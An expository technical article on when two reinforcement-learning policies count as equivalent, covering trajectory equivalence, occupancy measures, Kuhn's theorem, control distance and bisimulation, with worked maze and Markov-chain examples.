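# When Are Two Reinforcement-Learning Policies Equivalent? Trajectories, Bisimulation and State Abstraction

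## Policies, trajectories and what it means to compare them

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Training produces a policy, which gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each situation. Two policies can differ in every parameter and still act alike, or earn the same reward while acting differently. Anyone who wants to replace one policy with another, or to check that further training hasn't changed a policy's behaviour, therefore needs a standard for deciding whether two policies are equivalent. Several standards exist, and some pairs of policies are equivalent under one but not another.

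In a small example maze, an agent walks down a corridor to a fork. The goal is at the left end in nine runs out of ten and at the right end in the tenth. Reaching it earns one point, and a wrong turn ends the run with nothing. A sign in a side room shows where the goal is, but entering the room deducts 0.1 points. One agent, the reader, enters the room, stores what the sign shows and turns accordingly, so it collects 0.9 points in every run. The other agent, the guesser, walks past the room and always turns left, which also earns 0.9 points on average.

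These policies are the same when judged by average score, but if the goal moves to the right end in nine runs out of ten, the guesser's score drops to 0.1 while the reader's stays at 0.9. *On the Structural Non-Preservation of Epistemic Behaviour under Policy Transformation* (Galozy, 2026) describes a similar gridworld experiment with the same nine-to-one odds, in which the policy that ignored its cue did badly once the odds reversed.

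If the sign is instead in the corridor, where both agents pass it without a detour, and the goal is always on the left, the two agents do exactly the same thing in every run. No one could tell them apart from recordings of those runs. But the agent that reads the sign would still turn right if the sign pointed right. A claim that two agents behave identically is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the environments.

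### Decision processes, policies and returns

The usual model of an environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a reward $r(s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

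An agent cannot always observe the state. In the maze, the state includes which side the goal is on, and an agent at the fork cannot see that. Under such partial observability, the agent receives an observation $o$, which may be the same for several states.

A policy without internal state chooses its action from the current observation alone, with probability $\pi(a \mid o)$. A policy with internal state also uses information it carries from one step to the next, such as a recurrent network's memory or a hidden plan. Galozy writes this as $\pi(a \mid o,h)$, where $h$ is the internal state. The policy that reads the sign needs internal state because the fork looks the same whichever way the sign pointed. Without it, the policy would have to use the same action probabilities at the fork in both cases.

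A trajectory is the sequence of observations, actions and rewards in one run. (Where the agent observes the state itself, the trajectory lists states.) It leaves out $h$. For a policy without memory in a fully observed process, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is a simple product,

$$\Pr(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_{t}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t),$$

where $\mu$ gives the odds of each starting state. Once there are hidden states or memory, many hidden histories can lie behind one and the same record, and the probability of the record is the sum over all of them. Two policies can split that sum in different ways and arrive at the same total. This is how an internal difference can leave no mark on trajectories.

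The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually discounted by a factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay: $G=\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma=0.9$, the two average returns in the maze would be equal even without the entrance fee if reading the sign took one extra step, because the delay would reduce the sign reader's point to nine tenths of what a correct guess earns.

The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent first takes action $a$ and follows $\pi$ from then on:

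$$Q^\pi(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

When the guesser is at the fork and the goal is on the right, its state value is 0, since it is about to turn left, and the action value of turning right is 1. For a policy with memory, values also depend on $h$. The reader's value in the same position is 1 if its memory holds "right" and 0 if a fault has made it hold "left".

We can infer little from values about which policy produced them. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) note in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, that an MDP can have many optimal policies but only one optimal value function.

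Fixing a policy removes the choice of action from the model and leaves a plain random process, the induced Markov chain. Without memory its transition probabilities are

$$P^\pi(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a).$$

If a policy has memory, the state of the chain must be the pair $(s,h)$, because the next action may depend on information that is not in the environment's state. Suppose an agent tosses a coin at the entrance and uses the result to choose which way to turn at the fork. The environment's state at the fork is the same for heads and tails, so only $h$ determines which way the agent turns. If the comparison includes actions, each step of the chain must also be labelled with its action.

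Most of the theory compares states and rarely deals with policies directly, so we use induced chains to apply it to policies. We place the two policies' induced chains side by side in a single larger chain and check whether their starting states are equivalent. This check can detect a difference in memory only if $h$ is part of the chain's state.

### Equivalences and distances

An equivalence relation relates every object to itself. If it relates $x$ to $y$, it also relates $y$ to $x$, and if it relates $x$ to $y$ and $y$ to $z$, it also relates $x$ to $z$. It therefore sorts objects into classes that don't overlap. "Has the same average score as" is an equivalence relation on policies, but "scores within 0.05 of" is not, because a policy scoring 0.85 is within 0.05 of policies scoring 0.80 and 0.90, which are 0.10 apart.

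Measuring how much two policies differ requires a distance. A pseudometric $d$ assigns to each pair a non-negative number that is the same in both directions, is zero between a thing and itself, and obeys the triangle inequality $d(x,z)\le d(x,y)+d(y,z)$. Unlike a metric, a pseudometric can also put distinct things at distance zero. This is useful here because the pairs at distance zero form an equivalence relation. The gap between average scores is a pseudometric on policies, and it puts the reader and the guesser of the first maze at distance zero.

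Comparing policies also means comparing probability distributions, and two distances do most of the work. The total variation distance between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference in probability that they give to any event. For a finite set of outcomes it equals half the sum of the absolute differences,

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\tfrac12\sum_x |P(x)-Q(x)|.$$

The Kantorovich distance, also called Wasserstein-1, takes account of how far apart the outcomes themselves are. Panangaden (2022), in *Probabilistic bisimulation and related metrics*, pictures each distribution as a pile of sand. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much sand goes from each place in the first pile to each place in the second, and its cost is the amount moved times the distance moved. The Kantorovich distance is the cost of the cheapest plan:

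$$W_d(P,Q)=\min_{\omega}\sum_{x,y}\omega(x,y)\,d(x,y),$$

where $\omega$ ranges over the joint distributions that have $P$ and $Q$ as their two marginals.

Suppose one policy turns left with probability 0.9 and right with probability 0.1, and another turns left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. The total variation distance between them is $\tfrac12(0.3+0.3)=0.3$, because turning the first distribution into the second requires moving 0.3 of the probability from left to right. If left and right are at distance 1, the Kantorovich distance is also 0.3. If the two branches lead to nearly the same place and are only 0.2 apart, the Kantorovich distance falls to $0.3\times0.2=0.06$, while the total variation distance remains 0.3. Drawing the two turns independently is also a valid plan for moving the probability, but it moves $0.9\times0.4+0.1\times0.6=0.42$, more than necessary.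 The Kantorovich distance is the minimum over all such plans, so any single plan gives an upper bound on it. Total variation is the special case of Kantorovich in which every pair of different outcomes is at distance 1.

The Kantorovich distance suits reinforcement learning because it has a second form, which converts a bound on distances between states into a bound on differences in expected return. In this form, the distance is the largest gap in expected value between the two distributions, taken over all functions whose values at any two outcomes differ by no more than the distance between those outcomes. For example, let the left branch have value 1 and the right branch 0.8, so that the values differ by exactly the 0.2 that separates the branches. The expected values are then 0.98 and 0.92, and the gap is again 0.06.

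Whether two policies count as equivalent can depend on the distance used to compare them. In the first maze, the reader always enters the side room and the guesser never does, so they have no trajectories in common. The total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is therefore 1, the largest possible, but the gap between their average scores is 0.

### What an equivalence preserves

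Both numbers are valid, but the definitions of equivalence behind them differ in which properties equivalent policies must share. Policies with equal average scores are guaranteed to share only that average, in that maze with those odds. Policies with matching trajectory distributions share far more. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that if two simulators give matching trajectory distributions, every reward computable from a trajectory has the same distribution of returns in both. The same reasoning applies to two policies in one environment because it uses only the distributions.

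According to Panangaden, a behavioural equivalence should guarantee that an observer finds no difference between equivalent states, and that these states stay equivalent as they evolve. Equality of value doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose one state always leads to a state of value 0.5, while another leads to a state of value 1 or 0 with equal probability. If the rewards on the way are equal, the two starting states have the same value, but one step later the values differ.

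One equivalence is finer than another if it separates every pair that the other separates, and some more. A finer equivalence preserves more, but it treats fewer things as the same and leaves an experimenter more distinctions to test. For Markov chains whose states carry visible labels, *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* (2024) gives the standard ordering, in which bisimilarity is finer than equality of label sequences because bisimilar states always produce the same sequences with the same probabilities. For decision processes, however, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009), in *Equivalence Relations in Fully and Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, found that the relationship between the two notions changes with the amount and kind of partial observability.

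For some pairs of equivalences, neither is finer than the other. Two policies can earn the same score without responding to the sign in the same way, as the reader and the guesser do. Two readers respond to the sign in the same way, but if one dawdles in the corridor, it loses reward and their scores differ.

### Where bisimulation came from

Much of the technical work on these questions uses bisimulation, an idea with roots in probability theory and the study of programs. In probability theory, a Markov chain is lumpable if merging its states into blocks gives another Markov chain, whatever the starting distribution. *Minimising the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance* traces this notion back at least to John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960). Robin Milner wanted to say when two programs that store their data differently carry out the same algorithm, and in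 memos and a paper of 1970 and 1971 he defined a relation for this called simulation. *where simulation came from* (2025), a blog post that draws on Davide Sangiorgi's history of the field, describes the method as writing down the pairs of matching states and then checking each pair locally. Milner went on to study equivalences between communicating processes in 1980, and in 1981 David Park recast the idea as the largest relation that passes this check in both directions. Milner preferred the name bisimulation to Park's suggestion, mimicry.

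Those processes had possible and impossible moves but no probabilities. Larsen and Skou (1989), in *Bisimulation Through Probabilistic Testing (Preliminary Report)*, added probabilities by requiring related states to have equal chances of moving into each class of related states. For a plain Markov chain, this condition is the same as lumpability. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted algorithms for shrinking automata to MDPs. In 2003 Robert Givan, Thomas Dean and Matthew Greig compared several notions of state equivalence for MDPs and concluded that bisimulation was the most appropriate. They wanted smaller processes because these take less computation to solve. Bisimulation now has other uses too. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, uses bisimulation distances to decide how coarsely a learner should represent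 its task at each stage, and *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) applies them to agents built on large language models.

### Five views of equivalence

Two policies are trajectory-equivalent if they give every possible record of observations, actions and rewards the same probability in a stated set of environments. Bisimulation requires the situations that the two policies reach to match step by step. Matching situations must look alike and lead with equal probability to each class of matching situations. A policy's memory counts only if the situation is defined to include it. Value-consistent state abstraction merges situations whose values are equal or nearly equal, which removes differences that do not affect expected return. In a comparison by probes, an experimenter gives each policy some information, then presents a fixed observation and measures how the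 action probabilities change. A comparison of internal computation examines the mechanism that turns observations into actions, and it can distinguish two policies that behave identically in every environment.

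## The case for comparing policies by their trajectories

The main argument for comparing policies by their trajectories is that a policy affects the world only through its actions. A recurrent network's memory or a planner's simulations can change the environment and the rewards only by changing what the agent does. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman, 2022) builds this argument into its definition of a policy, which is any function from the history so far to a probability for each action, and treats everything inside the policy as a black box. An observer can in principle tell two policies apart if and only if they differ at some history that can occur.

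A comparison of this kind can demand more or less. Four standards are in use, and each is stricter than the one before it:

1. **Equal returns.** The two policies have the same expected return in a given environment.
2. **Equal counts.** On average, both policies take each action in each state the same number of times per run. If rewards are discounted, an action taken after $t$ steps counts as $\gamma^t$ instead of 1.
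3. **Equal trajectories.** Both policies give every trajectory the same probability in a given environment.
4. **Equal trajectories everywhere.** The same holds in every environment with the same interface, meaning the same possible observations and actions.

Equal trajectories imply equal counts, since a count is an average over trajectories. Equal counts imply equal returns, because the expected return is a sum over counts,

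$$\mathbb{E}[G]=\sum_{s,a}\mu^\pi(s,a)\,r(s,a),$$

where $\mu^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected count of action $a$ in state $s$. None of these implications runs backwards. For each standard except the last, the table gives a pair of policies that meets it and fails the next.

| Standard | A pair that meets it and fails the next |
|---|---|
| Equal returns | The reader and the guesser in the first maze |
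| Equal counts | "Left, then right" and a fair coin at each step (below) |
| Equal trajectories | Two agents passing a sign that always points left, only one of which would obey it if it pointed right |

Agents are usually compared by their returns, which are the easiest thing to check. In *General Characterization of Agents by States they Visit*, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) object that policies that behave differently can earn the same return. They prefer to compare the states that policies visit, which is close to comparing visit counts. Their method pools the states from many runs, fits a mixture of Gaussians to them, and then shifts the centres of the Gaussians to suit each policy. The distance between two policies depends on how far apart their shifted centres are. Like visit counts, the method ignores the order in which states are visited.

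### The same counts in a different order

Suppose a task has one state, two actions (left and right) and exactly two steps. Policy A plays left and then right, while policy B chooses by tossing a fair coin at each step. On average, each policy plays left once and right once, so without discounting both have expected return $r(\text{left})+r(\text{right})$, whatever the two rewards are.

Their trajectories are far apart. Policy A always produces left-right, while policy B produces left-left, left-right, right-left and right-right with probability 0.25 each. The total variation distance is

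$$\tfrac12\big(|1-0.25|+0.25+0.25+0.25\big)=0.75.$$

The difference matters to anyone who cares about more than the average score. If left gives one point and right gives none, policy A scores exactly one point in every run, while policy B scores zero in a quarter of runs and two in another quarter. Policy A would always get a bonus for using both actions, while policy B would get it in half of runs. This bonus depends on earlier actions, so it is not a reward on the current state and action alone.

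With a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, the fair coin no longer matches policy A, because policy A's discounted counts are 1 for left and 0.9 for right, while the fair coin's are 0.95 for each. A coin that lands on left with probability $1/1.9\approx0.53$ does match policy A's discounted counts, but its distribution over trajectories is still about 0.75 away from policy A's.

### Memoryless policies can match any counts

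This is an instance of a general theorem. Derman and Strauch (1966), in *A Note on Memoryless Rules for Controlling Sequential Control Processes*, considered a system with finitely many states and actions, a fixed starting state, and a controller that sees the state. The controller may use the whole history. They proved that some memoryless rule gives every state-action pair the same probability at every time step:

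$$\Pr_{\pi'}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)=\Pr_{\pi}(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)\quad\text{for all } t,s,a.$$

Their memoryless rule looks only at the current state and the time, and it may choose at random.

The construction is simple. For each time and state, the new rule copies the average behaviour of the old one:

$$\pi'_t(a\mid s)=\Pr_\pi(a_t=a\mid s_t=s).$$

Both rules begin in the same state. Suppose they give state-action pairs the same probabilities at time $t-1$. The next state depends only on the current state and action, so both rules also give each state the same probability at time $t$. By construction, they choose actions in each state at time $t$ with the same probabilities, so state-action pairs also have the same probabilities at time $t$ and, by induction, at every later step.

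The averaging loses the dependence between actions at different steps. Policy C, for example, tosses one fair coin at the start of the two-step task and plays the result twice, so it produces left-left or right-right. At each step it goes left with probability one half, so the matching memoryless rule is policy B, which tosses a fresh coin at each step. The two policies agree at every time step, but their trajectories are still 0.5 apart because the theorem matches each step separately. Descriptions of the theorem can obscure this limit. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021), which extends the theorem to agents that see each state a fixed number of steps late, describes a policy and its memoryless match as having the same "process distribution", but the equation it proves compares them only one time step at a time.

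The construction requires the controller to observe the state. In the maze, the current observation doesn't reveal the full state, so no rule based on it alone can reproduce the counts of an agent that remembers the sign. According to Feinberg and Shwartz in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, the construction works for countable state spaces and for Borel spaces, which include the usual continuous ones, but in more general spaces the conditional probabilities it copies may not exist. *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) cites the result from Martin Puterman's textbook on Markov decision processes, and Mansour's lecture notes (1999) give the same induction in *Markovian Policy*.

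Laroche and colleagues removed the clock. They proved that a memoryless rule that ignores the time can match the total discounted counts of any policy, and gave the formula for finite state and action sets:

$$\tilde\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\mu^\pi(s,a)}{\mu^\pi(s)},$$

where $\mu^\pi(s)$ is the total count for state $s$. The rule depends on the discount factor, as the two coins above did. The theorem requires the counts to be $\sigma$-finite, which for finite sets means that no pair has an infinite count. Discounting guarantees this. Without discounting the match can fail: in an endless task with one state, let a policy play right once and left ever after. A memoryless rule with any fixed chance of playing right would play it infinitely often, and one with no chance would never play it, so neither has a count of exactly one.

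In an example from Laroche and colleagues, one action continues the run and the other ends it. A policy that continues nine times and then stops always runs for ten steps. With no discounting, the matching memoryless policy stops with probability 0.1 at each step. Its runs also last ten steps on average, but one in ten ends at the first step. Laroche and colleagues note that this difference can matter for learning methods that use whole trajectories, such as Decision Transformers, which learn what actions went with high returns. They also proved that a matching memoryless policy can produce every finite stretch of behaviour that the original policy can, though it may also produce many others.

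In a fully observed environment, then, equal counts cannot show whether a policy uses memory. This is convenient when only the expected return matters, because memoryless policies are easier to analyse and can achieve the same return. But it is a reason to compare trajectories when checking whether two policies behave alike.

### Every utility at once

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) states precisely how much equality of trajectories guarantees. Yu wanted to know whether controllers that predict a future before acting can do anything that direct controllers cannot, and he considered equal scores on one benchmark reward too weak a test.

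In his setting a run lasts $T$ steps, and the policy sees the history of observations and actions, along with any instruction. His trajectories record these same items, without a separate entry for rewards. Two policies are control-equivalent over a family of environments $\mathfrak M$ if

$$P^{\pi}_{\mathcal M}=P^{\pi'}_{\mathcal M}\quad\text{for every }\mathcal M\in\mathfrak M,$$

where $P^\pi_{\mathcal M}$ is the distribution of trajectories that policy $\pi$ produces in environment $\mathcal M$. If the family has one member, this is the standard of equal trajectories, and if it contains every environment with the interface, it is the standard of equal trajectories everywhere.

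For policies that are not equivalent, Yu defines a distance. Let a utility $U$ be any rule that scores a whole trajectory between 0 and 1. The control distance is the largest gap in expected score that any such rule can produce, and it equals the total variation distance between the trajectory distributions:

$$\sup_{U}\Big|\mathbb E_{P^\pi_{\mathcal M}}[U]-\mathbb E_{P^{\pi'}_{\mathcal M}}[U]\Big|=\mathrm{TV}\big(P^\pi_{\mathcal M},P^{\pi'}_{\mathcal M}\big).$$

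Yu derives this from a standard characterisation of total variation. For finitely many trajectories, the reason is short. The gap in expected score is

$$\sum_\tau U(\tau)\big(P^\pi_{\mathcal M}(\tau)-P^{\pi'}_{\mathcal M}(\tau)\big).$$

The gap in expected score is largest when every trajectory that the first policy makes more likely scores 1 and all others score 0. Any other scoring drops part of a positive term or adds part of a negative one. The gap then equals the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any event, which is the definition of total variation. For policies A and B, the best utility gives 1 to left-right and 0 to every other trajectory. Policy A's expected score is 1 and policy B's is 0.25, so the gap is 0.75.

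If the distance is zero, the guarantee already described for matching trajectory distributions holds, even for rewards that depend on a hidden state. Given the full record of observations and actions, the probability of each hidden state depends only on the environment, provided that neither policy has private information about that state. Policies that produce the same distribution of records therefore also produce the same distribution of hidden states.

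A small distance guarantees less. The bound grows with the range of the scores, so if one outcome costs a million points, two policies at distance 0.001 can differ by a thousand points on average. Small differences also accumulate over a run. Yu shows that if two controllers' action probabilities differ by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation at every history that either can reach, their trajectory distributions differ by at most

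$$1-(1-\epsilon)^T\le T\epsilon.$$

The proof pairs the random draws in the two runs so that, as long as the runs have been identical, their next actions agree with probability at least $1-\epsilon$. After equal actions, the environment can respond in the same way to both. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and 100 steps, the upper bound on the probability that the paired runs differ is about 0.63. A one per cent difference at each step is therefore compatible with quite different behaviour over a whole run.

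### Predicting a future before acting

Yu's main application strongly supports the black-box view. A world-action model, a type of controller used in robotics, first draws a possible future $y$, such as the next few frames of video, with probability $q_F(y\mid h)$, where $h$ here is the history of observations and actions. It then draws an action that fits that future, with probability $q_I(a\mid h,y)$. A direct policy goes from history to action in one stage, so the two seem very different internally.

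Yu proves that every such controller has a direct policy with identical behaviour. To get it, average over the futures:

$$\bar\pi(a\mid h)=\sum_y q_F(y\mid h)\,q_I(a\mid h,y).$$

Suppose an agent at a fork imagines itself on the left branch with probability 0.6 and on the right branch with probability 0.4. It then turns left with probability 0.9 if it imagined the left branch and 0.1 if it imagined the right, so it turns left with probability $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$. A policy that turns left with probability 0.58 without imagining either branch makes each turn with the same probability as this agent.

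The proof is by induction on the length of the history. At the first history, both controllers choose each action with the same probability. The environment responds to the same action in the same way, so both controllers reach each next history with equal probability, and their action probabilities match again there. This doesn't depend on the details of the environment, so the controllers produce each trajectory with the same probability in every environment with the interface. Conversely, any direct policy is equivalent to a two-stage controller that always predicts the same dummy future and then chooses its action as the direct policy would.

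Yu's result assumes no limit on the controllers' size or form. When network size is limited, the two-stage design may represent a useful policy more efficiently, and predicting futures may help a network learn. He also shows that, with unlimited data and exact training, both designs learn the same action probabilities from the same demonstrations, provided the two-stage controller samples its futures. If futures 0 and 1 have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 and each leads to its own action, a controller that always picks the likelier future always takes the first action. It still has a direct equivalent, but not the same one as a controller that samples. Both controllers must also see the same history, since a controller with an extra camera can respond to things the other cannot.

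Another condition is that the controller draws a new future at each step, based only on the history. If it instead draws "left" or "right" once, with equal probability, and follows that choice for two steps, it is policy C. Averaging at each step with the original probabilities gives policy B, whose trajectories are 0.5 away from those of C. When the controller keeps its choice in memory, the averaging has to account for the agent's earlier actions.

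### Kuhn's theorem

Game theorists solved this problem in the 1950s. A player can randomise by drawing a complete plan before the game and following it, which is called a mixed strategy, or by making a separate random choice at each move, which is called a behaviour strategy. Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that if the player has perfect recall, meaning they remember everything they knew and did at earlier moves, every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that leads to each outcome with the same probability.

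The behaviour strategy works by updating the odds of each plan. Suppose that plan $\pi_i$ has initial probability $w_i$, and that the history $h_t$ contains actions $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$. The probability of plan $i$ given this history is proportional to

$$w_i\prod_{k<t}\pi_i(a_k\mid h_k),$$

and the behaviour strategy averages the plans' next actions with these updated weights. For policy C, the plans "always left" and "always right" start with equal weight. After one left, all the weight is on "always left". The equivalent behaviour strategy therefore tosses a coin for its first move and then repeats that move, and it produces left-left and right-right with probability one half each, just as policy C does.

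The weights do not depend on the environment's probabilities, which multiply every plan's weight equally and cancel. The same behaviour strategy therefore works against every opponent. *A Note on Kuhn's Theorem with Ambiguity Averse Players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) defines two strategies as equivalent if they give the same distribution of complete plays whatever the opponents do. If we treat the environment as the opponent, this definition requires two policies to give the same distribution of trajectories in every environment.

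For reinforcement learning, the theorem means that we cannot tell from trajectories when a policy made a hidden random choice. Suppose one agent randomly chooses which way to turn at the entrance of a maze, and another makes the same choice at the fork. Their trajectories look the same, although a bisimulation that includes the agents' internal states may distinguish them. A defender of the trajectory view accepts this because no score computed from a run could depend on the difference.

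Without perfect recall, the theorem fails. In an example from *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015), a single player moves twice and cannot remember the first move when making the second. If the player randomizes separately at each move, choosing the first option with probability $p$ and then $q$, the four outcomes have probabilities $pq$, $p(1-q)$, $(1-p)q$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. Drawing a complete plan at random in advance can give the first and last outcomes probability one half each. Separate randomization can't produce this distribution, because $p(1-q)=0$ requires either $p=0$, which rules out the first outcome, or $q=1$, which rules out the last. Kuhn also proved the converse, that the equivalence holds for every mixed strategy only if the player has perfect recall. Foo and Schipper (2025) point out in *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with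 Unawareness* that most textbooks omit the converse.

A recurrent network may not retain its whole history, which limits how the theorem applies. The equivalent behaviour strategy always exists as a function of the full history, but a network that has overwritten its record of past actions might be unable to carry it out. The two still count as equivalent under the trajectory view, which compares what policies do regardless of how much memory they need.

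### Histories that never occur

The main objection is that runs in one environment give evidence only about the histories that environment produces. If the sign always points left, the runs cannot show that only one of the two agents would obey it if it pointed right.

Some researchers don't count differences in states that neither policy can reach. In one of Kanervisto and colleagues' examples, two policies differ only in such states. Comparing their actions across all states puts them far apart, which Kanervisto and colleagues regard as a fault in the comparison. They are right if the environment will never change. But many people compare policies because they want to deploy one somewhere new, where states that were out of reach in the test may be common.

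The natural reply is to require equal trajectories in every environment with the same interface. In theory, testing one environment is enough. This environment ignores the agent's actions and draws each observation at random from all the possible ones. If the set of observations is finite and the number of steps is fixed, every sequence of observations can occur. Two policies with equal trajectories in this environment must choose actions with equal probability after every history they can produce in any environment, so their trajectories are equal in all environments.

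In practice, nobody can run that test in full, because even two possible observations over 30 steps give more than a billion sequences. The test can also be too strict. Most of those sequences would never occur in a real building or on a real road, and two policies that differ only on sequences that never occur may be interchangeable for practical purposes. Yu's definition allows for this by leaving the family of environments open, so whoever uses it has to decide which environments matter.

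A definition can cover all environments and still compare more than trajectories. Wilson (2025), in *Agent policies from higher-order causal functions*, calls two deterministic policies behaviourally equivalent if, in every deterministic environment and from every pair of memory and environment states, one step leads to the same reward, next environment state and next memory. Suppose two agents always act alike but store different information in memory, which they never use. Their trajectories are equal in every environment, but they are not equivalent under Wilson's definition because it also compares memory, as does a bisimulation that includes the internal state.

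Two policies can produce the same trajectories in every environment and still differ on histories that neither would reach. Policy A always plays left first, so running it in any environment won't show what it would do after playing right. That behavior doesn't affect any trajectory as long as the policy chooses all its own actions. It matters if an operator overrides the first move or a motor slips, and finding out what the policy would do then requires testing it on histories it wouldn't produce itself.

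## Bisimulation: equivalence checked state by state

Comparing policies by their trajectories means comparing whole runs, whose number grows exponentially with their length. Bisimulation checks only single steps. Two states match if they look the same now and have equal probabilities of moving to each group of matching states. Because those next states must pass the same check, agreement on one step extends to runs of any length. Bisimulation is defined on the states of a single process, so comparing policies means applying it to the Markov chains they induce.

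### The definition

Let $E$ be an equivalence relation on the states of an MDP, so that it sorts them into classes. $E$ is a bisimulation if, whenever it relates two states $s$ and $t$, every action $a$ satisfies two conditions:

$$r(s,a)=r(t,a),$$

$$\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)=\sum_{s'\in C}P(s'\mid t,a)\quad\text{for every class }C.$$

The first condition is that the action earns the same reward in both states. The second is that it leads into each class with the same probability from both. Two states are bisimilar if some bisimulation relates them. For random rewards, Castro, Panangaden and Precup (2009) require the whole reward distribution to match, because rewards with the same average can differ in other ways, such as their variance.

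*Bisimulation for Labelled Markov Processes* (Blute, Desharnais and colleagues, 1997) emphasises that the sums in the second condition are essential. Suppose $s$ always moves to $x$, while $t$ moves to $x$ or $y$ with probability 0.5 each. The individual probabilities differ, but if $x$ and $y$ are bisimilar, both $s$ and $t$ enter the class containing $x$ and $y$ with probability 1. *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, 2019) describes a grid and an exact copy of it, where the agent has a 50 per cent chance of jumping to the other layer at each move. The copy doubles the number of states without changing the task, and bisimulation merges each cell with its duplicate.

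We can treat the two conditions as a test of a proposed grouping of states, and checking a grouping takes only arithmetic. Otherwise the definition can seem circular, because we need the classes to check whether two states are bisimilar, but the classes depend on which states are bisimilar.

The grouping that puts every state in its own class always passes, but it merges nothing, so the useful relation is the largest one that passes. A largest one exists because joining two bisimulations gives another bisimulation. The join relates two states whenever a chain of pairs from either relation connects them, so each of its classes is a union of classes of the first relation and also a union of classes of the second. If two states have the same probability of moving into each of the smaller classes, they have the same probability of moving into their union, so the join passes too. Joining all the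 bisimulations gives the largest one, and two states are bisimilar exactly when it relates them.

Under the largest relation, two states are equivalent unless some difference, now or later, separates them. For example, if two states always give zero reward and lead only back to themselves, a relation can pass the test whether it merges them or keeps them apart, so the largest relation merges them.

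### Partition refinement on a five-state chain

Dean and Givan find the largest bisimulation by starting with the largest groups of states the rewards allow and splitting them only when necessary. For example, a process might have five states and a single action, which makes it a Markov chain.

| State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 (probability 0.3) or 4 (0.7) |
| 3 | 0 | 3 (0.5) or 5 (0.5) |
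| 4 | 0 | 3 (0.2), 4 (0.3) or 5 (0.5) |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

1. Group the states by reward. This gives {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5}.
2. Compare the probabilities of entering {5}. They are 0 from states 1 and 2, and 0.5 from states 3 and 4, so the first group splits into {1, 2} and {3, 4}.
3. Compare the probabilities of entering {3, 4}. From state 1 the probability is 0 and from state 2 it is 1, so these two states separate.
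4. Check the remaining pair. States 3 and 4 each enter {5} with probability 0.5. They also each enter {3, 4} with probability 0.5, which for state 4 is 0.2 + 0.3. Nothing splits, and the algorithm stops.

The final classes are {1}, {2}, {3, 4} and {5}. With several actions, the algorithm makes these comparisons for each action separately.

No split needs to be undone. Dean and Givan prove that if two states in a group have different probabilities of entering some current group, they must end up in different final classes. The final classes only subdivide the current groups, so two states with the same probability of entering each final class would also have the same total probability of entering each current group. Each split adds at least one group, so a process with $n$ states needs at most $n-1$ splits.

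Splitting too much is also safe if the final groups pass the test. The merged model is then larger than necessary but still correct. Dean and Givan use this for problems with too many states to list, where each state is a combination of variable values, such as "door open, battery low". When logical formulas over these variables describe the groups, finding the coarsest grouping is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case. Several planning algorithms of the time were in effect versions of the same procedure that needed less computation but sometimes split more than necessary.

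A small change in probability can stop two states from being bisimilar. If state 3 moved to state 5 with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, states 3 and 4 would no longer be bisimilar, and the chain would have no bisimilar pairs left. For this reason, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbation equivalence in labelled Markov chains*, consider exact equivalences unsuitable when the probabilities come from measurements. Bisimulation metrics address the problem by measuring how far two states are from being bisimilar.

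### What the merged model preserves

The merged model has one state for each class. Each merged state has the same reward as its members, and its transition probabilities are the sums from the second condition. In the example, the merged state {3, 4} stays put with probability 0.5 and otherwise moves to state 5.

With $\gamma=0.9$, state 5 has value $1/(1-0.9)=10$. The value $v$ of the merged state satisfies

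$$v=0.9\,(0.5\times10+0.5\,v),$$

which gives $v\approx8.18$. Solving the original five-state chain gives 8.18 for both state 3 and state 4.

In any MDP, bisimilar states have equal optimal values. The proof works backwards from the end of a run. Suppose that bisimilar states have equal optimal values when $n$ steps remain, and write $V_n(C)$ for the shared value in class $C$. With one more step to go, the best return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is

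$$r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_C P(C\mid s,a)\,V_n(C),$$

where $P(C\mid s,a)$ is the probability of entering class $C$. Every term is the same for a state bisimilar to $s$, so each action is worth the same in both. With no steps remaining all values are zero, so the claim holds for every $n$, and with discounting it carries over to endless runs.

Bisimilar states therefore also have the same best actions. This implies Dean and Givan's main guarantee, that solving the smaller model and giving each original state the action chosen for its class produces an optimal policy for the original MDP.

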